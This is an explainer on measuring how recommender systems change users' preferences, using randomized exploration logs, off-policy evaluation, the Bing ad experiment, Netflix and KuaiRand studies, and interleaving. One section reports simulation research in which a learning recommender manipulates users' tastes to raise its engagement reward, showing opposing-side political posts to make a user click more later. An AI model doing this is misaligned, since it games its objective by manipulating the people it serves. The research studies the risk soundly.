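# Using randomized exploration to measure how learning systems shift their users' preferences

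## What exploration traffic is and what it would have to measure

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. The items might be videos, news stories or jackets in an online shop. The system learns what to pick from how people respond to its earlier picks. Users can't respond to items they never see, so many systems also show some items partly at random to learn about them. Companies tolerate this randomness because it improves their recommendations. The same randomness might also show how far a system has changed what its users want.

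Suppose a video app fills one slot in a hundred with a video drawn at random from a pool of 5,000, each equally likely to be chosen. In the other ninety-nine, it plays the video it predicts the user will watch longest. Users cannot tell which slots are random. In January they finish one in ten of the cooking clips shown in random slots, and in June the same users finish one in four. Better targeting cannot explain the rise, because the app did not use its predictions to choose those clips in either month. Serving cooking clips for five months may have made users like them more. But the clips in the pool may also have improved, or a television show may have increased users' interest in cooking.

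The numbers are invented, but the app resembles a real one. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a public dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. Each time the recommender drew up a list for a user, the company had a fixed probability of replacing one randomly chosen video with another drawn uniformly from a pool of 7,583. It did this from 22 April to 8 May 2022 without users' knowledge, and it keeps the probability secret for commercial reasons. The data include 1,186,059 random exposures for 27,285 people, or about 43 per person, compared with about 11,800 ordinary recommendations per person over the month the data cover.

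Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, sort the videos into 38 content categories, so the typical person's 43 random videos come to roughly one per category. That is too few to measure how one person's taste changed, so any answer will have to be an average over many people. That average depends on who is included. Gao and colleagues started from over 200,000 users and dropped everyone who had been shown fewer than ten random videos, which presumably tilts the data towards heavy viewers.

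### How systems explore, and what the log has to hold

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose what to show, given what it knows about the user. Formally, a policy π gives each action *a* (showing a particular item) a probability π(*a* | *x*) in context *x*, which might include the user's history and the time of day. *Exploration traffic* is the part of a live system's output that the policy chooses at random so that the system can learn.

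The simplest way to explore is *epsilon-greedy*. With probability ε the system picks an item at random; otherwise it picks the item with the best estimated payoff. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes this method for a news page. The imaginary video app uses it with ε = 0.01.

*Thompson sampling*, described in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* by Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), spreads the randomness less evenly. The system keeps a probability distribution over how good each item might be, draws one value from each distribution and shows the item with the highest draw, so uncertain items get more chances than items with a long poor record. Suppose one thumbnail has 50 clicks in 1,000 showings and a new one has no record. If the system treats every click rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for the new thumbnail,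 its draw will be the higher one about 95% of the time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at the games platform Roblox, argue in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* that this common default is wasteful. In a live test, they set the starting distribution so that a new thumbnail would outdraw the current leader 3% of the time in one group and 10% in another.

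As clicks come in, a Thompson sampler's distributions narrow and its choices become less random. This suits a company but is inconvenient for anyone studying how people respond to the same familiar items over half a year, because the sampler soon stops experimenting on those items.

The industry also uses the word "exploration" more loosely. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) defines exploration content as new or under-explored posts that are still gathering early signals, and does not require them to be chosen at random. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) treats exploration as a way to enlarge the stock of items that find an audience, and measures growth in that stock over seven days and over three months. The "long term" in its title therefore refers to changes in the catalogue, not in users. Only the randomized part of exploration traffic is useful for measuring change in users.

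A showing's *propensity* is the probability with which the system chose the item it showed, and it measures how random the showing was. In the imaginary app, a video from the pool that lacks the top score has a propensity of 0.01 divided by 5,000, or two in a million. If the top-scored video is also in the pool, its propensity is 0.990002. An analyst uses the propensity to work out how many similar showings that never took place each recorded showing must represent. Without propensities, the analyst can hardly tell a log with plenty of random variation from a log with none.

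Each row of a usable log therefore records the context, the action, the response and the propensity. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published such a log from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop, in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. For seven days in late November 2019, the site chose at random, for each showing, between a Thompson sampling policy and a purely random one. Shoppers clicked on 0.50% of the items that Thompson sampling chose and 0.35% of the random ones, so full randomness reduced clicks by about 30%. As *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out, a firm wants its users to have a good experience while it collects such data, so the random share of a live feed is likely to stay small.

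Many logs lack the fourth entry. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, report that technology firms do not routinely log propensities. Calculating them for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation, and an algorithm can often sample an item without computing its probability. They propose a method that takes less computation, which is to log one item that the user could have seen but did not, along with the ratio of the two items' probabilities. They call each such row a "micro experiment". Each has a single participant, and ordinary use of a recommender or chatbot produces them continuously. Athey and colleagues want to learn how features of content, such as a friendly tone, affect outcomes such as engagement, and they do not propose the method for tracking changes in preference.

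Zhang and colleagues note that even the Kuaishou data omit the probability that a random video was inserted, its position in the list and the video it replaced.

### Three reasons why behaviour changes

Logs record behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people want. Zhang and colleagues compared the average share of a video that people watched in the ordinary Kuaishou feed and in random insertions, using the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos. It was 0.336 in the ordinary feed and 0.133 for random insertions. By their accounting, about 73% of the gap between category averages arises within individual videos, and the rest comes from the different mix of videos in each log. The most likely reason is that the ordinary feed shows each video to the people most inclined to watch it, though Zhang and colleagues present the accounting as description and claim no mechanism. A better match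 between video and viewer can raise viewing by a factor of two and a half without any change in taste.

*Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that separates the match from the taste. The model uses potential outcomes, a standard device in statistics. Each user has one outcome under the old version of a system and another under the new, and the effect of the change is the difference between them. The analyst sees only one of the two outcomes for each user, but randomly assigning users to versions makes it possible to estimate the average difference.

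In this model, behaviour depends on the version in force, the system's state *S* and the user's preferences *U*. The state is everything the system has stored or inferred about the user, and nobody observes the preferences. Both develop over time. *Y*(*w*, *S*, *U*) is behaviour under version *w*, where *w* = 0 is the old version and *w* = 1 is the new. *S*₀ and *U*₀ are the state and preferences that some months of the old version would produce, and *S*₁ and *U*₁ are those that the new version would produce over the same months. In simplified notation, with every term averaged over users, the effect of the change splits into three parts.

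The *direct effect* is the immediate change in behaviour when the system changes and the user has not yet adapted:

$$\text{direct} = Y(1, S_0, U_0) - Y(0, S_0, U_0)$$

The *personalization effect* is the change that arises because the system has updated its picture of the user:

$$\text{personalization} = Y(1, S_1, U_0) - Y(1, S_0, U_0)$$

The *user-learning effect* is the change that arises because the user has changed, with personalization held fixed:

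$$\text{user learning} = Y(1, S_1, U_1) - Y(1, S_1, U_0)$$

When we add the three lines, the middle terms cancel, leaving *Y*(1, *S*₁, *U*₁) − *Y*(0, *S*₀, *U*₀), the total effect. The total does not depend on the order in which we replace the old values with the new ones, but the parts can. If a keener cook gets more out of a well-informed feed, some of the gain comes from the taste and the information together, and the order determines which part includes it.

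Suppose the direct effect of a new version is 5.0 extra minutes of viewing a day, the personalization effect is 1.0 and the user-learning effect is −3.0, for a total of 3.0. An ordinary A/B test, which gives the new version to a random half of users, would show a gain of five minutes at first and three minutes later on. An analyst who attributed the whole decline to user learning would estimate its effect as a loss of two minutes instead of three, because better personalization offset one minute of the loss. If the personalization effect had been 3.0 instead, the measured gain would have stayed at five minutes throughout, and the test would not have revealed the considerable change in users.

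So watching behaviour over time is not enough, even in a randomized test. Munro and colleagues show that the cookie-cookie-day experiment, which is meant to isolate user learning, gives biased estimates once a system personalizes. They propose designs that also intervene in the personalization.

Random variation is well suited to estimating the direct effect. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses chance variation in what Netflix shows its subscribers to estimate how recommendations steer their choices, and checks the estimates against a five-week experiment with about a million users in each of eight arms. Estimating the user-learning effect also requires measuring how people with preferences *U*₁ and people with preferences *U*₀ respond when the system's state is held fixed.

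A random slot partly holds the state fixed, since the draw ignores the user's profile. This makes the January and June comparison attractive, although this use is an inference from how such data arise, and Gao and colleagues do not suggest it for theirs. But no user in the imaginary app has preferences *U*₀, because everyone has spent the same five months with the same policy, which chose 99 of every 100 slots. To compare *U*₁ with *U*₀ directly, the app would have to randomize months of viewing instead of single videos.

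### What "preference" means here

The model's working definition of a preference is whatever governs a person's choices when the system's state is fixed. This is broad enough to include boredom, habit and familiarity with the screen as well as a new love of cooking. If a user learns that a red badge always leads to an advertisement and stops tapping it, she has changed in the sense of *U*, though few people would say that the app had altered what she wants. Much of the user learning that companies look for is of this modest kind. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a quick test for user learning that Microsoft applies to many of its experiments, mainly to find out whether an experiment must run longer before the measured effect settles.

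The definition also excludes wellbeing and considered judgement, meaning what a person would endorse after thinking it over. Someone may watch more gambling videos every month while wishing she didn't, and the measurement would include only the watching. A change in *U* also doesn't count for or against the system that caused it, since people regularly acquire tastes from teachers and friends and are often glad they did.

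*U*₀ describes people who had the old version, with whatever influence it had on them, so the effect is relative to that version and not to having no recommender. Changes that would have happened anyway, such as the seasons or the television show, appear on both sides and cancel out, which is the main reason for defining the effect as a difference between two versions rather than two dates.

### Why measure it at all

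Recommenders can have an incentive to change their users' preferences, which is a reason to measure whether they do. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. A recommender that aims for long-run engagement can also gain by changing its users, as a simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) illustrates. The system makes 30 recommendations in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on right-wing ones. Seeing right-wing posts raises her chance of clicking on left-wing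 ones, to at most 75%. Thirty left-wing posts at the starting rate would bring in about twelve clicks. If ten right-wing posts were enough to reach the 75% maximum (an assumption made here for the arithmetic), those ten would bring in about one click and twenty left-wing posts after them would bring in about fifteen, for a total of sixteen. A Q-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error which choices produce the most clicks over the whole sequence, found this kind of strategy. It first tested which side the user favored, then showed mostly posts from the opposing side, and then showed posts from the user's own side, which the user had become more likely to click on.

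A system that looks only one click ahead has no incentive to change users' interests for the sake of later clicks. Krueger and colleagues found, however, that selecting among such systems can bring the incentive back. When they trained many short-sighted recommenders side by side and repeatedly replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest, the simulated users' interests drifted faster and further than without the selection, at least among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. The same might happen when a company tests several short-sighted models and keeps whichever retains users longest, though the experiments did not test this.

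This argument about incentives is not evidence that any deployed system shifts its users' preferences to please them more easily. Krueger and colleagues say that the shifts in their toy news site occur "by construction", because every article shown increases interest in its topic. They tested whether the training method makes those shifts larger. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their own simulation highly abstracted and concede that it adds less to our understanding of real systems. They also report that a cruder policy, which recommended at random for a third of the sequence and then stuck with the best source so far, earned similar rewards, so the incentive to change users need not be strong even where it exists. Sparr (2022), whose master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* extends their work, says it does not attempt to prove that such tampering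 is happening now. An incentive may be too weak to matter, or too hard for an algorithm to find. A system can also change its users' tastes as a by-product, with no incentive to do so. Simulations cannot settle how often real people's preferences are shifted in either way, and whether a given shift would amount to manipulation is a separate question.

### Four approaches

Researchers can try to measure the user-learning effect in four ways, most of which they developed for other purposes. They can reuse exploration logs, treating the random slots a company already serves as an ongoing experiment and using the propensities to estimate how people would respond to a different policy. They can run long experiments, keeping random groups of users on different versions for months and then comparing the groups under the same conditions. They can model preference change by training a model on past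 behaviour to predict how a policy will change users' preferences, then comparing the prediction with a course of change they consider acceptable. Or they can work from outside the company, using volunteers, automated accounts that pose as users, or their own feed. *WatchLens* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides such a feed through an open-source video platform that stores the policy and the ranking position with every event.

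## The case for reusing exploration logs

Reusing exploration logs is the cheapest of the four approaches, because the company has already run the randomized exploration and stored the results. The basic statistics are also well established. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data logged under one policy to estimate how another would have performed, so engineers can judge a new policy before any user sees it. Studying changes in the users themselves takes further steps, and published work has taken only some of them.

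### Estimating what another policy would have done

Suppose 1,000 people open a video app once each. Half are keen cooks and half are football fans. The app shows a cooking clip to each cook with probability 0.9 and to each fan with probability 0.1, and shows everyone else a football clip. 450 cooks see the cooking clip and 180 finish it, while 50 fans see it and five finish it, so 37% of the people who see the clip finish it. If the app had shown the clip to everyone, the rate would have been much lower, since fans make up half of the users but only a tenth of the people who saw it.

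The propensities can be used to correct the estimate. A fan had a 10% chance of seeing the clip, so each fan who saw it counts as ten fans. A cook had a 90% chance, so each cook who saw it counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11, cooks. The 180 finishes by cooks then count as 200 and the five by fans as 50, which makes 250 finishes among 1,000 people, or 25%. This matches the average of the cooks' 40% and the fans' 10%, as it should when the audience is split evenly between them.

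The general formula comes from the same reasoning. Let μ be the logging policy, π the policy to evaluate and *r*(*x*, *a*) the average response to action *a* in context *x*. The value of π is the average response it would produce:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)\Big]$$

Nobody has run π, so there is no data to average directly. But multiplying and dividing each term by μ changes nothing:

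$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\, r(x,a)\Big]$$

This is now an average over the actions that μ takes, and the log is a sample of those. With *n* logged showings and responses *y*, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

The *importance weight* *w* is the probability of an action under the policy being evaluated, divided by the action's propensity. In the example, the cooking clip has a weight of 10 for fans and 1.11 for cooks. The football clip has a weight of zero because the new policy never shows it.

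Dividing by μ makes sense only if the log has *support*, meaning that the logging policy has some chance of taking every action the evaluated policy would take. If the app had never shown the cooking clip to fans, no weight could have recovered their response. The propensities must also be correct, and nothing outside the logged context may influence both the choice of item and the response. A system that chooses items at random and records the probabilities meets this last condition by design, which is the main appeal of exploration traffic.

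Large weights are the main practical problem. Two more fans finishing the clip by luck would have raised the estimate from 25% to 27%, whereas two more cooks would have raised it by only about 0.2 points. A video with a propensity of two in a million would have a weight of 500,000 under a policy that always showed it. Zhang and colleagues show the effect of large weights in simulated logs where they knew the true propensities and the right answer. When the logging policy rarely took some of the actions that mattered, the weighted log had an effective sample size of only 5.3% of its nominal size. Weighting by the true propensities then gave larger errors than a cruder method that subtracts each user's average (0.052 against 0.021). In a further run with five times as many showings per user, the weighted error fell from 0.054 to 0.026, so the error came largely from noise.

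*Clipping* limits this noise. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) set a maximum weight and give every row above it a weight of zero. In practice they use the fifth-largest weight in the data as the maximum, though they acknowledge that the theory requires choosing it before looking at the data. Clipping biases the estimate, but by no more than a known limit. When the log covers everything the new policy would do, the weights average one before clipping. If they average only 0.5 after clipping, the estimate omits half of the new policy's behaviour.

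In the example, a maximum weight of 5 excludes all the fans. The cooks alone contribute 200 finishes per 1,000 people, or 20%. The weights average 0.5 after clipping, which means half the population is missing. Those people could have finished the clip always or never, so the true rate is somewhere between 20% and 70%. The 20% has a sampling error of about 2.6 points either way at 95% confidence. A larger log of the same kind would reduce that error but not the 50-point gap. To close the gap, the app would have to show the clip to a larger share of fans. If it did so with probability 0.3, their weight would fall to 3.3 and the estimate would include them.

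The *doubly robust* estimator adds a model that predicts responses. It averages the model's predictions for the new policy and then uses the importance weights only to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{DR}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi) + w_i\big(y_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here *r̂*(*x*, *π*) is the predicted response to whatever π would show. Suppose the model predicts that 38% of cooks and 12% of fans will finish the clip. By chance, the clip reaches 60 fans instead of 50, and six of them finish it. Plain weighting now gives 26%. The doubly robust estimate is 24.8%, closer to the true 25%, even though both predictions are slightly wrong. As Athey and colleagues note, the method gives the right answer in large samples if either the propensities or the response model is correct. A firm that logs true propensities already meets this condition, so adding a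 response model mainly makes its estimates more precise.

### The Bing experiment

Bottou and several co-authors worked at Microsoft and tried these methods on its search engine, Bing. Bing places some ads above the search results, in the "mainline", and others in a less noticeable sidebar. Each ad's score is roughly the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance of a click, and the ad enters the mainline only if its score passes a threshold called the reserve. A lower reserve lets more ads into the mainline.

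Bing ran a five-week experiment on a slice of its traffic, multiplying all the mainline reserves on each page by a random factor. The factor averaged one and followed a log-normal distribution with a σ of 0.3, which put 95% of the draws between 0.52 and 1.74. The experiment produced data on 22 million result pages. To estimate the effect of raising the reserves by, say, 20%, Bottou and colleagues weighted each page by the probability density of its factor under the higher setting divided by its density under the setting actually used, so pages that had drawn a high factor counted for more.

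They then checked the estimates from the randomized pages against a second slice of traffic of equal size, which ran with reserves about 18% lower. The ads per page, clicks and revenue measured there closely matched the estimates. A third slice ran the ordinary system, to measure any harm from the randomization. The randomized pages carried slightly more mainline ads, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly. They could also use the same 22 million pages to estimate the effects of changes that nobody had planned to study, such as making the reserves depend on the search query.

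The report from Bing separates two sources of uncertainty, as the cooking example did. Its *outer* confidence interval reflects the limited number of pages, so a wide one is a reason to collect more data of the same kind. Different randomization is needed when the *inner* interval is wide, because that interval reflects the behaviour that clipping removed. The inner intervals widened sharply once the hypothetical reserves moved outside the range that the random factor had covered.

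Some of that missing exploration was recoverable. Users see the ads on a page but not the scores behind them, and many different reserves would have produced the same ads. So Bottou and colleagues replaced the probability of the factor with the probability of the resulting set of ads, which made the weights less extreme and extended the range of reserves they could assess. A study of preferences could likewise weight categories of video instead of single videos, as long as the differences within a category do not affect the outcome.

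However, the experiment deliberately excluded changes in users. Bottou and colleagues asked how the system would have performed under other reserves "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They therefore randomized individual page views without regard to who was searching. The same person might get a page crowded with ads at nine o'clock and a sparse one at ten, so nobody built up a distinctive history of crowded pages. They acknowledge that too many irrelevant ads can train users to ignore ads altogether. In principle, they say, one could link a user's pages and model the accumulated effect, but they considered this fairly easy for a thirty-minute session and practically impossible for several weeks. They recommend instead watching other measures of satisfaction, such as human judges' ratings of ad relevance.

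### Random exposures as treatments and as probes

Off-policy evaluation in this form holds users fixed and varies the policy. Researchers can also use the same randomization in two ways to study how users change.

A random exposure can serve as a treatment. In each person's first random slot in January, some people get a cooking clip by chance and others get something else, so the two groups start out alike on average. Any later difference between them, beyond sampling noise, is an effect of that clip and of whatever followed from it. But observing that difference in the ordinary feed would mix any change in taste with the personalization effect, since finishing the January clip also changes what the system shows next.

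A random slot can also serve as a *probe*. Because the video is chosen without using the app's predictions, the person's response shows how much they currently like that sort of video. The earlier comparison of January with June used only probes, so it could not rule out outside causes such as a television show.

Using both together removes both problems. The analyst groups people by the random draw in January and compares how they respond to random cooking clips in June:

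$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_{\text{June probe}} \mid \text{cooking clip in January}\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_{\text{June probe}} \mid \text{other clip in January}\,\big]$$

The television show reaches both groups, so its effect cancels out, and because the June clips were chosen at random, targeting does not affect the comparison. This design is derived from how exploration logs arise, and none of the studies discussed below carries it out in full.

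Suppose each group supplies a million probes, and people click on 5.0% of them in one group and 5.1% in the other. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.050 \times 0.950}{1{,}000{,}000} + \frac{0.051 \times 0.949}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.00031$$

or about 0.031 percentage points. The difference of 0.1 points is a little over three standard errors, so chance would rarely produce it. With a million probes in each group, exploration traffic can detect a change in one click per thousand showings.

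This calculation treats every probe as independent, which would be roughly true if each came from a different person. If each person supplied 43 probes, the average in the Kuaishou data, and stable differences between people accounted for 5% of the variation in clicks, the standard error would grow to about 0.055 points. The same difference would then fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. It is therefore better to spread a given number of probes across more people. A large company can collect many probes from many people. If each of Kuaishou's 300 million daily users watched 100 videos a day and one in a hundred were random, the app would collect 300 million probes a day.

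Three qualifications apply even to a perfect log. First, the effect of the January clip includes the effects of all the cooking clips that the system served because of it, so it shows how far the whole system moves people, not what one clip does. Second, the app chooses the June probe at random but not the videos around it, and a cooking clip may do badly after four other cooking clips. Third, only people who still use the app in June can respond, so if the January clip drove some people away, the treated and untreated people who remain are no longer comparable.

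### Which logs would support this

The design needs a log that tracks the same person over time, which most public datasets with random exposures don't provide. Gao and colleagues compare the main ones. Two Yahoo! logs record 45.8 million and 27.8 million displays of randomly chosen news stories, but they have no user identifiers, so researchers cannot link displays to the same person. The Open Bandit data from ZOZOTOWN also lack user identifiers. Two smaller datasets, Yahoo! R3 and Coat, identify users but don't record times, and they contain only 54,000 and 4,640 ratings of randomly chosen items. KuaiRand is the only dataset in the comparison that has user identifiers, times and random exposures. It also records twelve kinds of response, from likes to a "hate" button, and each user's ordinary viewing for the two weeks before the random insertions began.

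KuaiRand could support a small version of the treatment-and-probe design. If its 38 categories were equally common, grouping its 27,285 users by the category of their first random video would put about 720 in each group. Each user would later see about one more random video from that category. At a click rate near 5%, the standard error for a single category would be about 0.8 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Pooling all the categories to test whether a random video raises interest in its own category would lower the standard error to about 0.13 points. That is enough to detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.3%, but not the rise to 5.1% in the earlier example. The random insertions also lasted only 17 days.

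Zhang and colleagues come closest to looking for change in these data. They split the 17 days into an early and a late period and followed 8,983 users and 3,680 videos that appeared in both the ordinary feed and the random slots in each period. For every category, they computed the gap between the share of a video that people watched in the ordinary feed and the share they watched in random slots. The average gap was 0.178 early on and 0.173 later, a difference well within sampling error, and they report no clear drift. But their aim was to check whether company dashboards give a fair picture of each category. The gap would stay constant if a growing taste for a category raised both shares equally, so the result is little evidence of whether people changed.

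The same audit does show why probes are worth having. Zhang and colleagues ranked the categories by how much of each video people watched, once using the ordinary feed and once using random slots. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78. When they ranked the categories by clicks, the correlation was only 0.44, so clicks in the ordinary feed would be a poor substitute for probes. A finding about "preference" may also depend on which response the analyst picks.

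### How close published studies come

Advertisers have a commercial reason to study how exposure changes people, since they pay to show ads to audiences that may be tired of them. *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* (Moriwaki, Fujita et al., 2019) studied ads that urged lapsed players to return to a mobile game. Almost two-thirds of users saw the same ad more than once within 24 hours. The researchers gave each user a fatigue score for each ad by adding up past exposures to that ad and a fraction of the exposures to similar ones. Someone who had seen a blue ad three times and a somewhat similar yellow one once had a score of about 3.4 for the blue ad. The researchers added this score and its square to the model that predicts clicks, so they could estimate whether repetition helped, hurt, or did first one and then the other. In a live test, the model with the fatigue score earned more clicks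 and brought back more players than the existing system.

This resembles a treatment followed by a probe, where earlier ads are the treatment and the response to the next ad is the probe. But people who browse more also see more ads, and nobody randomized browsing. *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* (2024) relies on deliberate randomization instead. It uses three months of data to build bidding policies that respond to fatigue and another two months to estimate their results by importance weighting. Because the randomization assigned each user a fixed setting, the log could not be used to simulate a policy that adjusts its bids as a user grows tired. In both cases, users become bored with an advertisement rather than developing a new taste.

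In *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference* (2023), Cai, Feng and colleagues asked how recommending one item changes the chance that a user will like another. They considered a randomized trial for each pair of items too costly and potentially bad for users, so they used ordinary logs. Their main data cover 750,434 readers of Microsoft News and 97.6 million showings of stories. For each pair of stories, they compared people who had already seen the first story with people who had not, within short periods. They matched the two groups on how often their members clicked overall and in the first story's category.

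For pairs of stories with somewhat similar readerships, the estimated effect was positive in 57% of cases and averaged 0.75 percentage points. Readers clicked on about 4% of what they saw on the site. When the stories also shared a category, the effect was positive in 66% of cases and averaged 1.24 points. For stories in different categories, it was close to zero. Cai and colleagues conclude that recommendations on Microsoft News unavoidably lead to filter bubbles, in which a feed keeps reinforcing a person's existing interests.

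The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. After matching, general click rates still differed significantly at the 1% level in about 8% of the groups compared, when chance alone would produce 1%. The system also chose who saw the second story. Someone who reads about tennis will receive both tennis stories and click on both, and two click rates describe her interests only roughly. Both reinforcement and incomplete matching would produce positive effects concentrated within categories. Random insertions would distinguish between the two explanations, because chance would decide who saw each story.

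In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) report a purpose-built experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. They randomly divided each user's 750 most highly recommended films into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. It never recommended those in the second, but surveys asked users what they expected of them, which brought the films to their attention. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the surveys. Across more than 1,000 users over six months, users watched about 3.0% of the films in the first group, about 1.4% of those in the second and 1.2% of those in the third.

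So recommendations did much more than remind people that a film exists, and the surveys suggest why. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. A probe would detect this change in users, but it is closer to taking advice than to acquiring a taste. Aridor and colleagues also found that watching a film changed what people expected of similar films, while a recommendation alone did not. If this holds elsewhere, random exposures will affect people's wider tastes mainly when they watch what they are shown.

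Their design compares each person's recommended films with the same person's other films. If the experiment made someone keener on films in general, she would watch more from all three groups and the comparison would miss the change. Any reuse of logs should avoid this problem, for example by comparing people with different random histories.

### The Netflix study

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* reuses incidental variation on the largest scale. It fits a model of daily choices to about two million American subscribers and 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. In simplified form, the appeal of title *j* to user *i* on day *t* is

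$$u_{ijt} = A_{it} \cdot B_j + \beta_j\, C_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

*B* describes the title's characteristics, *A* describes how much the user currently values each one, *C* indicates whether Netflix recommended the title that day, and β is the boost from a recommendation. The last term is random. The full model has separate boosts for different parts of the home page.

Recommenders show people items they are already likely to want, which makes it hard to separate the boost from a recommendation from the user's existing taste. The study compares users who are identical in the data the recommender uses but receive different recommendations, and attributes those differences to the recommender's random exploration. It does not use logged propensities, so the randomness is an assumption, which the study tests with its five-week experiment.

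In each of the eight arms, Netflix made a different category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent at the expense of other titles. The study then measured what share of the viewing lost by the less visible titles moved to each other title, and what share left Netflix altogether. These shares had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's predictions, which accounted for 73% of the variation. Estimating the model from part of the experimental data instead of the ordinary logs gave similar boosts. This is good evidence that researchers can use incidental randomness to estimate the immediate effect of recommendations.

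Using the model, the study estimates that replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce viewing by 16%. It adds that this is likely an underestimate, because subscribers would probably come to trust the recommendations less. The model doesn't account for this change in users, much as the Bing experiment didn't account for users learning to ignore ads.

The study also explains why people are more likely to watch a title Netflix recommends to them than an average subscriber is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference is because Netflix picks people who already like such titles, and 42% is because those people respond more strongly to recommendations for them. The remaining 7% or so is the boost that a recommendation would give an average subscriber. A uniformly random slot measures the response of average users, so unless analysts weight the results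 towards the people the system would target, they may underestimate the system's influence on the people it affects most.

The study's working model of a major platform lets preferences change from day to day, because the weights in *A* depend on everything the user has watched so far. If someone watches a film about sport, the model can predict more interest in sport the next day. The study argues that exploration also helps to identify this effect, because a chance recommendation leads some people to watch titles they would otherwise have missed. Exposure to a title serves as the treatment here.

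But a change in *A* may mean that the film gave the viewer a new interest in sport, or that it revealed one she already had. The study's stated focus is on modelling how preferences evolve rather than on separating these two possibilities. The eight-arm experiment doesn't separate them either, since it tests how viewing moves between titles when their prominence changes. To isolate the change in taste, Netflix could take subscribers who received a sports film by chance and similar subscribers who did not, and compare how the two groups respond to later random recommendations of sport.

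## Interleaving two systems in front of the same user

A ranker is the part of a search engine or recommender that puts items in order. Comparing two rankers on separate groups of people takes large samples, because people differ from one another far more than most rankers do. *Interleaving* avoids most of this variation by mixing the two rankers' results in one list, showing the mixed list to everyone in the test and counting which ranker's items people pick. Companies use it to find the better ranker quickly, and it is among the most sensitive tests of preference they run. But it is poorly suited to detecting changes in preference, because every user sees results from both rankers.

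### How a team draft works

Suppose ranker A orders five news stories as election, storm, football, budget, recipe, and ranker B orders its five as storm, football, murder, election, celebrity. *Team-draft interleaving* merges the lists the way two captains pick teams. In each round, a coin flip decides which ranker picks first, and each ranker then adds its highest story that is not yet in the merged list. One possible draft follows.

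| Round | Coin favours | First pick | Second pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | election (for A) | storm (for B) |
| 2 | B | football (for B) | budget (for A) |
| 3 | B | murder (for B) | none, the list is full |

Readers see election, storm, football, budget, murder, with no sign of which ranker picked each story. Each click counts for the ranker that picked the story, and the ranker with more clicks wins that list. A reader who opens football and murder gives B a 2–0 win. One who opens election and murder produces a tie, which is not counted. B has three stories here and A only two, but the coin evens this out over many lists.

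If readers had no preference, each decided list would be like a coin toss. In *n* decided lists, B's wins *W* would average *n*/2 with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. The sign test therefore computes

$$z = \frac{W - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

and chance alone takes *z* beyond 2 in either direction only about one time in twenty.

*Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (Türkmen and Hienert, 2026) used team-draft interleaving and a sign test to compare five recommenders on GESIS Search, a search engine for social scientists. One recommender beat another by 769 wins to 590 (*z* ≈ 4.9), while another pair finished 606 to 613 (*z* ≈ −0.2). The recommendations drew only about 500 clicks a week, and comparing all ten pairs took about 23 weeks.

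*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the draft that flips the coin once per search. When both rankers would pick the same item next, the item joins the list but counts for neither. If A went first, the news example would produce the same five stories, but a click on football would no longer count for B. An older variant, balanced interleaving, takes nearly equal numbers of top results from each ranker and can favour one ranker when the two lists are almost identical. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* corrects this with importance weights.

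A team draft shows whose results people click more when two rankers are mixed, which isn't quite the same as how many clicks each ranker would earn alone. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) uses a three-document example to prove that the average outcome of a team draft can differ from the true difference in click rates.

### Why it needs so few people

Suppose readers click on ten stories a week on average, with a standard deviation of ten because some read far more than others, and ranker B would raise the average to 10.2. An A/B test would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance threshold.

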